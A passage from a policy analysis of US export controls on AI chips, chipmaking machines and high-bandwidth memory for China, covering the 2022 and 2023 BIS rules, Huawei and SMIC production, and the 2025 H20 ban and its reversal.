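| Chip | Processing score | Links, gigabytes a second | Licence for China under the 2022 rule | Licence for China under the 2023 rule |
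|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | At least 4,800 | At least 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | Same as the A100 | 400 | No | Yes |

In 2023 BIS dropped the link test. A score of 4,800 was now enough by itself, so the A800 and H800 needed licences however slow their links were. (In one reply to public comments, BIS said it was keeping the link-speed measure, but the new limits do not include one.)

BIS also added a test of *performance density*, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a designer could have avoided the control by cutting a chip in half. Suppose a chip of 800 square millimetres scores 4,800. Each half would score only 2,400, and the customer could buy twice as many. But each half would still have a density of 6, and the new rule required a licence for data-centre chips with a density of at least 5.92 and a score of at least 1,600. CSIS summarises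 the revision as a cut in the threshold from 4,800 to 1,600, which leaves out the density condition. For example, a chip that scored 2,000 with a density of 2 was still free of the control.

The revision spared most consumer products in a different way, by excluding chips that scored below 4,800 and were not for data centres. Sellers of the strongest gaming chips, and of a middle band of data-centre chips, could notify BIS and wait 25 days to see whether it objected.

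Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate how much difference the tighter limits made. Among Nvidia chips released up to 2025, the best one available in the United States has 3.54 times the processing score of the best one that could have been exported to China under the 2022 limits. Under the limits of early 2025, which kept the 2023 thresholds for processing and density, the ratio is 23.6. These ratios compare individual chips, not the two countries' total compute.

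BIS's choice of score also suggests which aim shaped the rule. Scientific simulations, such as those of nuclear explosions, tend to need the high precision of 64-bit numbers, while AI developers can use 16-bit numbers or shorter ones. BIS used 64-bit performance to help define a supercomputer for a separate control in the same rule, but for individual chips it counted whichever precision gave the highest score, which on AI chips means the shorter numbers. In 2023 it asked the public for help excluding more chips that would raise no concerns about training large AI systems. The immediate target was therefore the training of large models in China by anyone, and military use was the official reason for targeting it.

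### Evidence of a practical aim

On most of the six tests, the controls look practical. BIS named the capabilities it worried about and explained how advanced chips contributed to them. It also picked a product that China needed and could not easily replace. CSIS cites an estimate that Nvidia accounted for 95 percent of AI chip sales in China.

Officials also tried to keep Chinese chips from replacing American ones, which they would not have needed to do if they had wanted only publicity. In September 2022 the public knew only that the Commerce Department had written to Nvidia and its rival AMD to restrict their best chips. Critics objected that this would hand Nvidia's Chinese customers to Chinese chip designers, who would then have the revenue to catch up. CSIS thought this criticism was valid for the letters alone but that the full rule addressed it. In October BIS also restricted chipmaking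 machines, and it used the foreign direct product rule to stop factories abroad from making advanced AI chips for Chinese designers.

The timing is also consistent with this. Officials began working on chip-related controls as early as the presidential transition. The Wire China reports that at a Christmas party in 2021, with Russian troops massing near Ukraine, Sullivan asked why the United States should not do to Russia what it was already planning to do to China. Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could get the H100, which was about to go into full production.

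Two political events complicate this account, though they can explain little more than the date of the rule, because Biden had approved the plan months before either one. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and China responded by firing missiles into the waters around the island. One former official says the reaction created an "enabling environment" for the controls but denies that they were a direct response to it. The second event was the congressional elections, which came a month after the rule.

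China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 21 percent in 2022 to 13 percent in 2024, but this is weaker evidence of cost than it seems, because the company's revenue from China almost tripled over the same period. Nvidia lost potential sales, although it could keep selling to China with the A800 and H800. Triolo adds that nobody carried out a cost-benefit analysis of the 2022 controls. If so, officials imposed them without carefully weighing the economic cost, although under the Export Control Reform Act they are supposed to consider the economic impact fully before they act. In 2023, BIS said that it took such concerns into account but that they "cannot deter" it from protecting national security.

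Enforcement had a large gap in the first year because Chinese companies could seek restricted chips through subsidiaries and partners abroad. BIS then extended the licence requirement to 43 more countries and to the overseas operations of companies headquartered in China. It also gave exporters five new warning signs to look for in a transaction.

### The year the A800 stayed legal

Nvidia could sell the A800 in China for about a year, which is awkward for the practical reading. According to CSIS, Raimondo warned Nvidia that if it redesigned a chip around a threshold to enable Chinese AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day," but BIS was much slower to control the A800.

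In August 2022, before there was any rule, the administration privately informed Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the A100 and H100. Another letter could probably have stopped sales of the A800 within weeks.

The delay mattered because it gave Chinese companies time to stockpile chips. CSIS mentions evidence of significant stockpiling in this period, and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reportedly later used a few thousand H800s. When companies complained that the 2022 rule had taken effect too abruptly, BIS replied that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts for supercomputers and acquire chipmaking machines. Under the link test, they had about twice that long to buy some of Nvidia's best processors.

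One explanation is that officials made a mistake and took time to work out how to correct it. Sullivan told Schneider that the link-speed criterion "didn't make sense" and that the administration was "learning as we went". BIS had 43 public comments to answer, several about how unclear the original score was, and it developed the new formula with a committee of technical advisers from industry. BIS could have sent Nvidia a letter before finishing this work, but officials may have wanted to settle on a better threshold before they banned another chip.

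The agencies also argued for months about where to set the threshold, according to four former officials who spoke to The Wire China. Commerce's proposal to allow a chip like the A800 suggests that the department, which was responsible for the rule, was fairly comfortable with the loophole, or at least with the amount of computing power getting through it. The agencies disagreed about how much to deny China and at what cost to American companies, and they would have had little reason to spend months on that if the controls were only symbolic.

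The most likely domestic audience was Congress. Republicans had welcomed the 2022 rule and wanted more, and in 2023 the House Foreign Affairs Committee accused BIS of too often putting the commercial interests of individual companies before national security. BIS therefore had a domestic reason to be seen closing the loophole. But it could have satisfied most critics by banning just the two chips that had drawn the most attention, and it also added the density test to block a workaround that was much harder to explain to the public. The delay is better evidence of a divided government than of a symbolic aim.

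### Messages to allies and to Beijing

The controls did send a message to US allies. By October 2022, Washington had been in talks with the Netherlands and Japan over chipmaking machines for months. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, said that month that Washington was willing to act alone as a "down payment", to show its allies that it "had skin in the game". This is very close to Fearon's idea of sinking costs. The Netherlands and Japan had agreed to follow by the end of January 2023.

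The signal served the practical aim, which depended on the allies' cooperation. It is less clear that the allies were responding to America's sacrifice. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, says that Japan's main motive was to prevent military uses of AI in China. He also says that its government would rather accept the lost sales than a conflict with the United States, which sounds more like a response to pressure than to persuasion.

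The controls also sent a signal to Beijing. Senior officials hailed the rule as a paradigm shift, according to *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. In his September speech, Sullivan had pointed to the restrictions on Russia as proof that export controls could be "a new strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries. But he also says the administration kept the controls narrow partly to avoid provoking China into a dramatic response, such as cutting off rare earths. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said the approach was to "compete like hell" while using intensive diplomacy to keep the competition from becoming a conflict. Officials would have had less reason to moderate their approach if the main purpose had been to show resolve.

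Matt Axelrod, who ran export enforcement at BIS under Biden, says that China in particular accuses the United States of using export controls for economic leverage, and that Washington has consistently denied it. Lamb (2022), an opinion columnist for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, instead attributed America's wider security strategy to a "Cold War mentality". One commenter on the BIS rule made a milder version of the economic accusation, calling the controls contrary to American support for free trade. BIS replied that they "were not implemented as protective trade measures".

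How convincing the denial is depends on what "leverage" means. If it means holding back a commercial rival, Sullivan's speech lends some support to the accusation, because he listed economic growth among the reasons for leading in computing, and the ban covered Chinese companies whether or not they had any military business. If it means imposing the controls to trade them away, the events of 2022 and 2023 suggest otherwise, since the Biden administration's main change to the chip thresholds was to tighten them. But Axelrod spoke in 2025, after the Trump administration had lifted its controls on chip-design software in a deal over rare earths, which made the denial much harder to defend.

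## Controls on chipmaking machines and memory

The chip thresholds got most of the attention in 2022 and 2023, but the controls on machines and memory may matter more in the long run. A ban on finished chips becomes pointless once China can make good ones itself, and a lithography machine keeps producing chips for many years after delivery. Machines are also harder to smuggle than chips, which are small and made by the million. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* is sceptical of the controls in general but accepts that they could work for machines, which are heavy, sell in small numbers and are difficult to install and maintain.

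High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that AI chips rely on, matters for a similar reason. A country that can make the processors but not the memory still can't make a competitive AI chip. In the podcast transcript *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* (Welch and Schneider, 2024), Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis says HBM makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of a chip like Nvidia's H100.

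### Machines, from 2019 to 2023

The Dutch government imposed the most important restriction. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* reports that in July 2019 the first Trump administration persuaded it to cancel a licence for ASML to ship an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. SMIC could not buy one elsewhere because ASML was the only supplier.

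In December 2020 the US government put SMIC on the Entity List, but it aimed the restriction at items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres and below. That description covers EUV machines but arguably not older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which can make both ordinary and advanced chips.

BIS went much further in October 2022. It controlled exports of some machines to all of China, and of others depending on what the receiving factory made. It also barred "US persons", meaning American companies, citizens and residents, from helping advanced Chinese factories without a licence. Besides delivering machines, toolmakers help plan factories, repair equipment and train staff, and some had done contract research on advanced processes for Chinese clients. BIS also cut off China's own toolmakers from American parts.

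Japan's matching controls took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September, nine and eleven months after the American rule. Chinese factories used the time to stock up on equipment. Patel says China's share of the big toolmakers' sales rose from about 30 percent to the high 40s, and Gregory Allen of CSIS, on the same podcast, thinks Chinese firms bought three to five years' worth of equipment. In July 2024 ASML's chief executive said the Chinese firms were struggling to "digest" it.

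American toolmakers benefited from this. According to CSIS, revenue at the three largest grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024. They also shipped more of their machines from factories abroad, because some controls applied only to exports from the United States. American firms sold $1.60 of equipment in China for every dollar of equipment exported there from the United States in 2021, and $3.10 in 2024.

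### The Mate 60 Pro

Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro phone on August 29, 2023, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, found that SMIC had made the phone's processor with a 7-nanometre process. The United States had cut Huawei off from TSMC's factories in 2020, and the 2022 rules were supposed to keep SMIC from making chips this advanced.

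SMIC had no EUV machine, and the physics explains why that mattered. The narrowest line that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly

w = k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k is a factor that factories struggle to push below about 0.28. The best DUV machines use light of 193 nanometres with an NA of 1.35, which gives a line of about 40 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and with an NA of 0.33 the same formula gives about 11. "7 nanometres" is a trade name that no longer measures anything on the chip, but the finest wiring on such a chip is about 20 nanometres wide, half of what a DUV machine can print at once.

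SMIC's engineers got around the limit with *multi-patterning*. They split a dense pattern into two or more sparse ones, printed the first, etched it into the wafer, and printed the next in the gaps. The technique was already known, since TSMC had used it to launch its 7-nanometre process in 2018. But every extra pass takes up machine time and has to line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres, and a mistake can ruin the chip.

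This lowers the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Large chips suffer most, because each is more likely to contain a defect. A common approximation is

Y = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the chip. Epoch AI, a research group, gives an example based on a later Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. If 70 percent of those chips work, only 12 percent of AI chips of 800 square millimetres would work at the same defect density. Huawei seems to have designed around the problem. It built its 2025 AI chip from two pieces of about 665 square millimetres each and its 2026 chip from two of about 400, which by the same formula would raise the yield of each piece from 18 to 35 percent.

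The 70 percent figure is an assumption, and outsiders have to estimate SMIC's real yields. Tom's Hardware, a computing news site, says they are far below TSMC's at comparable nodes. It also cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Huawei AI chip, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC.

Critics took the phone as proof that the controls had failed. Defenders pointed out that SMIC was working slowly and expensively with old machines, while TSMC was already making 3-nanometre chips for Apple. Raimondo told a House committee that September that the news had upset her, but that the government had no evidence China could make such chips at scale.

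The phone was poor evidence about the 2022 rules because TechInsights had already found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine in July 2022, three months before BIS issued them. SMIC's record since the phone is better evidence about the EUV ban. Three years later, its best process in mass production is still in the 7-nanometre class. Epoch AI estimates its density at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half that of the TSMC process Nvidia is using for its newest chips, and expects the ratio to stay at about two to one through 2030. So the ban has probably capped how good SMIC's chips can be, but it has done much less to limit how many SMIC can make, since a factory can add DUV machines as long as somebody will sell them.

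### The December 2024 package

BIS did not restrict high-bandwidth memory (HBM) until December 2, 2024, more than two years after it restricted the processors that depend on HBM. In the same package, it extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking machines. American law can now apply to a machine built anywhere if it contains a chip made with American tools, as almost every machine does. The extension covered toolmakers that were shipping from Singapore and Malaysia. BIS also added 140 names to the Entity List, most of them Chinese toolmakers.

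The American controls had large gaps. Japanese and Dutch companies were exempt when they shipped from their home countries, because their governments had their own controls. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, complain that those controls typically come six months after the American ones, if at all. They add that Chinese factories, including some of SMIC's, could still buy an ASML machine capable of making 7-nanometre chips.

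Memory suppliers had until December 31 to comply. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of HBM to China in December alone, out of a total stockpile of 13 million. The full stockpile, by their estimate, was enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. At that ratio, the December shipments would supply about 860,000 chips, more than the 805,000 they expected Huawei to make in all of 2025. BIS almost certainly knew of this risk, since it had cited stockpiling to defend the abrupt start of the 2022 rule.

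The listings also had gaps. BIS left out CXMT, China's largest memory maker and its best hope of producing HBM, even though it was blocking China from buying foreign HBM. Allen called this "baffling". According to Patel, CXMT had already avoided the 2022 rule, which covered memory at 18 nanometres and below, by relabelling its 17-nanometre process as 18.5. BIS also left out SMIC's newer factories, because the company says they make only older kinds of chip. Patel estimates that more than half of Huawei's factories were left out too. An official told the Financial Times that the controls focused on advanced production, and another person said that some of the Huawei plants were not yet running. Patel objects that companies buy a factory's machines before it makes any chips, so most of the equipment is already installed by the time officials have proof.

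In September 2025 the Trump administration tried to solve the problem of sister firms more generally. Its Affiliates Rule extended the controls on listed companies to firms in which they held at least half the shares. BIS suspended the rule about six weeks later, in November, as part of a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) describes this as breathing room for the truce.

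### What China makes now

The most recent count of China's AI chip market, by the research firm IDC, covers the first half of 2026. TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports that Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, and Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. Four other Chinese suppliers together had 19 percent of the market. Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026) puts the domestic share at more than half of a market that Nvidia supplied almost alone before the controls.

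These are shares of units and can't be converted into shares of compute. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same count, IDC did not specify which Nvidia chips it included. The count is also hard to reconcile with Huang's remark, quoted by Tom's Hardware, that Nvidia's share in China had fallen to zero. American rules are only part of the reason for the decline. By the time Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, Beijing was steering buyers towards Chinese chips, according to *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026).

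Only estimates are available for all of 2026. Epoch AI's median is 1.5 million Huawei chips, up from 800,000 in 2025. Its breakdown by source of memory is more informative than the total.

| Huawei chip | Estimated output, 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that Chinese firms can supply |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
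| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

Only about one chip in six uses Chinese HBM, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out this year. It calls its smuggling figures highly speculative. It estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will provide less than 4 percent of the total compute that Nvidia ships worldwide.

Patel and colleagues predicted in 2025 that Huawei would make fewer than a million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Huawei will probably make more than that, mainly because it designed a chip that doesn't use HBM. That chip, the 950PR, is meant for processing a user's prompt, which depends less on memory speed than generating the answer does. The HBM shortage has therefore affected what Huawei's chips are good for as well as how many it can build. In a further sign of the shortage's importance, Patel and colleagues report that Chinese trade negotiators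 asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but not those on lithography.

Others think factory capacity is the tighter limit. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider it a more pressing problem than chip design. Patel and colleagues forecast in 2025 that SMIC would have capacity to spare, but chips that need no HBM still use SMIC's wafers, and smaller designers have to compete with Huawei for them. One of these designers, Cambricon, aimed to make 500,000 chips in 2026, which Tom's Hardware said would depend on SMIC. IDC's figures imply that Cambricon shipped roughly 100,000 in the first half. Whichever limit is tighter, the controls contribute to it, since the memory shortage comes from the memory rules and the shortage of factory capacity comes partly from the machine rules.

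Chinese state media describe an industry that no longer needs foreign suppliers. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports record quarterly revenue of $3.19 billion at SMIC. The unexpected demand was for products such as memory controllers, so the figure is weak evidence of 7-nanometre output. The news from CXMT is more relevant. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) reports that CXMT began mass production of its fifth generation of ordinary memory in September, and that Huawei has brought its next AI chip forward by nine months.

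Forecasts for later years depend heavily on CXMT. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output in 2028 would be about 1 percent of Nvidia's. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, it would reach 12 to 18 percent of Nvidia's expected 2028 output. China would still be far behind, but Huawei would be making more than ten times what it makes now, which might be plenty for military purposes.

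### Did the controls cause the drive for self-sufficiency?

Those who think the controls backfired can cite CSIS's *Limits* paper. It says the restrictions prompted an "all-out, government-backed effort" and warns that this effort could produce better technology than the West is withholding.

China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips began before these controls. In addition to the 2014 plan to lead the world in chips, Allen's CSIS paper on allied controls cites a 2006 science plan that called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. A 2015 road map set targets for particular machines, including a Chinese EUV machine before 2030. Naura, a leading Chinese toolmaker, also received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, the year before BIS's main rule.

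It is harder to tell whether the controls sped up the drive. Allen concedes that China's leaders saw a turning point in April 2018, when Washington cut off American chips to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC began removing American technology from its supply chain, an effort that occupied more than 800 people full time. No significant controls applied to YMTC then, so it was acting out of fear of future ones.

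But the 2022 rules do not seem to have set off a boom in research spending at China's listed toolmakers, which was growing very fast before 2022 and has grown slightly more slowly since. Allen suggests that enthusiasm for replacing foreign machines was already close to its maximum, while the new rules made it harder to do so by taking away foreign parts and expertise. He admits that the data fit other explanations, such as the rush to stockpile foreign machines. The data also leave out Huawei's secretive equipment subsidiaries. In 2023 Chinese toolmakers still supplied only about 10 to 15 percent of the equipment bought in China, nearly all of it for older kinds of chip.

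Allen also points to solar cells and electric cars, where China came to dominate or compete with the best without American controls to provoke it. These cases show that selling freely to China doesn't keep it dependent, but chipmaking machines are much harder to copy than solar panels, so controls could still affect how hard China works to build its own.

The controls probably strengthened China's existing ambition to become self-sufficient, most of all between 2018 and 2020, and made it harder to fulfil. Threatening controls that then come late or leak strengthens that ambition while doing less to obstruct it, because Chinese firms have a reason to switch suppliers and time to buy what they need first. This is a criticism of how Washington carried out the policy more than of the policy itself.

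### Symbolism, lobbying or allies

In designing the controls, officials chose their targets well but defined the limits badly. They picked machines and memory that China could not make and that very few countries sell. To stop CXMT's relabelling, BIS wrote the physical dimensions of a memory cell into the 2024 rule, a measure nobody would choose for its publicity value. The stated purpose, to limit China's ability to produce advanced chips, was equally specific.

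The timing of the December package also makes it less likely that it was a bid for votes, since BIS published it four weeks after the Democrats lost the presidential election. The package had been under discussion for so long that suppliers and customers knew roughly what was coming. That advance notice made the controls less effective at denying access to the technology, but it would have weakened a dramatic gesture at least as much.

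Enforcement was weak. Schneider noted on the day of the release that no American or Japanese toolmaker had received a large penalty, and that an investigation of Applied Materials, the largest American toolmaker, was unresolved. Allen attributes part of the weakness to BIS's habit of treating a Chinese factory as innocent until it has proof, as a court would, rather than acting on suspicion, as a security service would. That habit would explain why BIS left some Huawei plants unlisted, even if it had no wish to spare them.

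American companies bore some costs, but rising sales in China offset many of them, so willingness to bear costs is a poor guide to officials' sincerity here. Those sales also give the companies an obvious motive to lobby. Officials responded to failure by closing the offshore route in 2024 and adding language about physical links between neighbouring factories. But they made such changes about once a year, while Chinese buyers looked for loopholes constantly.

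The gaps in the controls help to separate the remaining explanations. Trouble with allies accounts for the Japanese and Dutch exemptions, and perhaps for the month's grace on HBM. Samsung was selling about 30 percent of its HBM to China, and Patel notes that the leading American buyers no longer wanted the older type it had in stock. Allies' interests explain less about why CXMT, Applied Materials' biggest Chinese customer, was left off the list. Patel points out that most of the 140 names on it were the toolmakers' Chinese competitors, and few were factories that bought their machines. Restricting Chinese toolmakers makes sense as denial, because it slows the effort to replace foreign equipment, but leaving out the factories makes sense mainly as a concession to industry. It would be odd to write some 200 pages of rules just for publicity, though 140 is an impressive number for a press release,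 which is the best argument for a symbolic aim.

None of these explanations fits the Affiliates Rule. The administration had already made this fix, then gave it up in return for a truce with China, putting bargaining ahead of restricting China's access to the technology.

How far the allies constrained Washington is also debatable. Schneider argues that the United States could have used the foreign direct product rule to compel Japanese and Dutch firms, but that the Biden administration chose not to because it valued cooperation. Congress is now considering compulsion through the MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill. It would restrict sales of the more advanced DUV machines to China and servicing of those already there, and would give allies 150 days to adopt matching rules, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). IO+'s *ASML caught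 between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk for ASML at up to $9 billion. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" in December 2026, a remark that Chinese state media publicised in People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). A week earlier, his foreign minister had said in Beijing that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls.

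## The H20 ban and its reversal in 2025

Before it gave up the Affiliates Rule, the Trump administration had already given up another control in dealing with China. In April 2025 the government stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to Chinese customers. In July it promised to allow the sales again, and in August it asked for 15 percent of the proceeds. Officials had justified the ban on security grounds, but they justified lifting it by citing a trade deal and a theory that the sales would keep China dependent on American technology.

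### A slow processor with fast memory

Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay under the 2023 limits. The chip performs 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its processing score is 148 × 16 = 2,368, less than half the limit of 4,800. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls it a degraded version of the H200, which has more than six times its processing power.

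The 2023 limits did not cover memory, and Nvidia restricted the H20's memory much less than its processing speed. According to ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20*, the H20 has more memory than the banned H100 and can read it faster. That matters because a chip has to read through a model's weights for every new word it produces. If the weights fill 80 gigabytes and the chip can read 4,000 gigabytes a second, it can read them 50 times a second, so a single user receives at most 50 words a second, however fast the processor is. In training, the chip processes thousands of words each time it reads the weights, so it does far more arithmetic per reading, and a slow processor limits its speed.

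According to ChinaTalk, the H20's peak output in tokens (words or pieces of words) per second is 20 percent higher than the H100's. The advantage is clearest when a chip serves few users at once. With many users, the chip can apply each reading of the model's weights to all of them, so processor speed matters more.

By 2025 running models had also become part of developing them. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wanted the H20 banned, points out in *The H20 Problem* that developers use such chips to generate training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results. The institute estimated that China already had about a million H20s. The technology companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion worth of additional H20s, or about 1.3 million chips.

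### From ban to revenue share

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American investors with a strong model, and Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) describes the H20 ban as a response to it. The Institute for Progress also made a legal argument. American rules already barred exports of such chips for Chinese supercomputers, and about 2,700 H20s in one place would be powerful enough to count as one. To obey the rule, the three companies would have had to spread their order over nearly 500 separate clusters, which would be an inefficient way to train or run large models.

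The Institute for Progress also cites an NPR report of April 9 that the administration had backed off a crackdown on the H20 after a dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club. On the same day, the government privately told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the chip to China. Five days later it added that the requirement would last "for the indefinite future". Nvidia (2025) said in a securities filing that the government's reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The institute took this as official confirmation that the exports broke the existing rule, but the filing mentions only a risk. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory or link speeds. Nellis and Freifeld report in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that it applied to AMD's MI308.

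Nvidia eventually wrote off $4.5 billion of H20 stock and purchase commitments. It had sold $4.6 billion of the chips that quarter before the ban and could not ship another $2.5 billion, according to the results TipRanks quotes in *Nvidia reports Q1 adjusted EPS ex-H20 charge impact 96c, consensus 93c*. *Nvidia beats on Q1 revenue* (2025) reports that the company expected to lose roughly $8 billion more in the following quarter.

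In June, American and Chinese negotiators met in London to discuss rare earths and China's access to American chips, according to Future Commerce's *The First 100 Days*. In July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, and Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences for the H20.

On television on July 15, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave two reasons for allowing H20 sales to China. He linked the sales to a deal over rare-earth magnets (Newsio, *Commerce Secretary Lutnick says China is only getting Nvidia's 4th best AI*, 2025). He also wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack" (Rabello, *Lutnick*, 2025). He said the United States would stay a step ahead of what China could build and sell it only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip.

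On August 10, Lowenkron and Sasso (2025) reported that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from these chips in China in exchange for the licences. Trump confirmed the deal the next day, saying he had first wanted 20 percent and calling the H20 "obsolete" (Fortune, 2025). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the arrangement as a model for other companies, but by the end of August the government had published no regulation requiring the payment, and Nvidia was warning investors of possible litigation (Fortune, 2025). Some lawyers doubted that the payment was legal, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In December, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said AMD was ready to pay, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AMD chief says company ready to pay 15 per cent tax* (2025).

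The licensed sales produced little revenue to share with the government. In August Nvidia said it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the next quarter if geopolitical problems eased, according to the call transcript published by AlphaStreet. *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, in Nvidia's annual report, puts H20 revenue under the new licences at about $60 million. AMD sold about $390 million of MI308s to China in the last quarter of 2025. Fifteen percent of the combined sales is less than $70 million, and the companies may not have paid it.

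### Was the ban a bargaining chip?

The Wire China concluded that the motive for the controls was shifting from security to economic leverage. A former official who served under both Trump and Biden told the publication that Washington was "in a transactional environment".

The H20 ban probably began as a way to deny China the chips and became leverage once the shortage of magnets started to hurt. A threat works only if the target knows what it has to do, and in April the government told Nvidia that the license requirement was indefinite, with no known condition for lifting it. Officials' ability to trade a restriction away doesn't prove that it was leverage from the start, because a government can trade away something it originally meant to keep. The controls on chip-design software are a clearer case of leverage, since Washington imposed them in May to retaliate for China's rare-earth restrictions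 and later traded them away.

It is also uncertain whether officials lifted the ban to get magnets. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) credits Huang's personal lobbying. Some officials told The Wire China that the strategy had not deliberately changed, but that a policy vacuum had left decisions to the president's whims. The White House had closed the National Security Council directorate that helped design the Biden controls, and BIS had lost at least 30 percent of its staff working on export policy and licences. Washington had also given up the software controls, so it is hard to say what allowing H20 sales added to any trade. Lutnick's statement remains the best evidence that there was one, although it also made a favour to Nvidia look like a way to win a concession from China.

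The second premise is that the target values what the sender is withholding. Chinese companies' orders showed that they wanted the H20. Huawei's best chip reportedly ran models at about 60 percent of the H100's speed, which would make it about half as fast as the H20, and the Institute for Progress thought Huawei might have parts for only about a million of them. But the Chinese government controls the magnets, and it soon discouraged companies from buying the H20. Perhaps it valued the chip less than they did, or perhaps it wanted Washington to think so. Either way, the companies' orders were weak evidence of what China's leaders would concede for access.

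The last premise is that trading a security control away makes later security claims less credible. Sullivan told The Wire China that chip controls "should not be up for negotiation". The reasoning can be put in numbers. Suppose a Dutch official thinks there is an 80 percent chance that Washington restricts chips purely for security. Suppose also that such a government would trade a control away in one negotiation out of ten, while a government that uses controls as leverage would do so in six out of ten. After watching Washington make such a trade, the official should lower the 80 percent to

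(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.4

or 40 percent. The figures are invented, but the direction is the same whenever bargainers make such trades more readily.

The effect on allies' behaviour is less clear. Japan seems to have followed the 2022 controls partly to avoid a conflict with Washington, and a government that complies under pressure can keep doing so without believing the reasons given. Still, the Trump administration was pressing allies harder to match American controls while giving them more reason to doubt the purpose. Tang and Tran similarly criticise the "mixed signals" about American aims in January 2026, when Washington reopened H200 sales while Congress was trying to restrict remote access.

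Trump refused to let China have the B30A, a version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip, during later trade talks, according to the Institute for Progress. His refusal suggests that the administration did not see the controls only as leverage, though China may simply not have offered enough in exchange.

Bargaining, like denial, is a practical aim, but governments that want to bargain, to deny China a capability, or to put on a display should each behave differently.

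| Aim | The measure succeeds when | What the government should do next |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | China has less compute than it would have had | Keep the control while the technology matters |
| Bargaining | China gives something in return | Lift the control, as promised |
| Display | The intended audience notices | Nothing, unless the audience is still watching |

An official can therefore want both denial and a bargain at first, but has to choose when China makes an offer.

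### Dependence as a security gain

The administration replies that selling the H20 was itself good security policy. Developers who write software for Nvidia's chips find it expensive to switch. Their purchases fund Nvidia's next chips instead of Huawei's, and Washington could later cut off the supply.

Brookings thinks the controls backfire by spurring China's own chip industry. It adds that Huawei already sells phones and network equipment around the world, so if its AI chips came close to America's, foreign customers might buy a complete Huawei system. Rostoum, writing for the Washington think tank CEPA, says the controls were also hurting American exporters and provoking retaliation over minerals.

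Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia chips. They have continued to do so through years of controls, so it is not obvious that Washington needs to sell them more chips to keep them dependent. Defenders of the sales can answer that many of these chips are old purchases and that the dependence will fade as the chips wear out.

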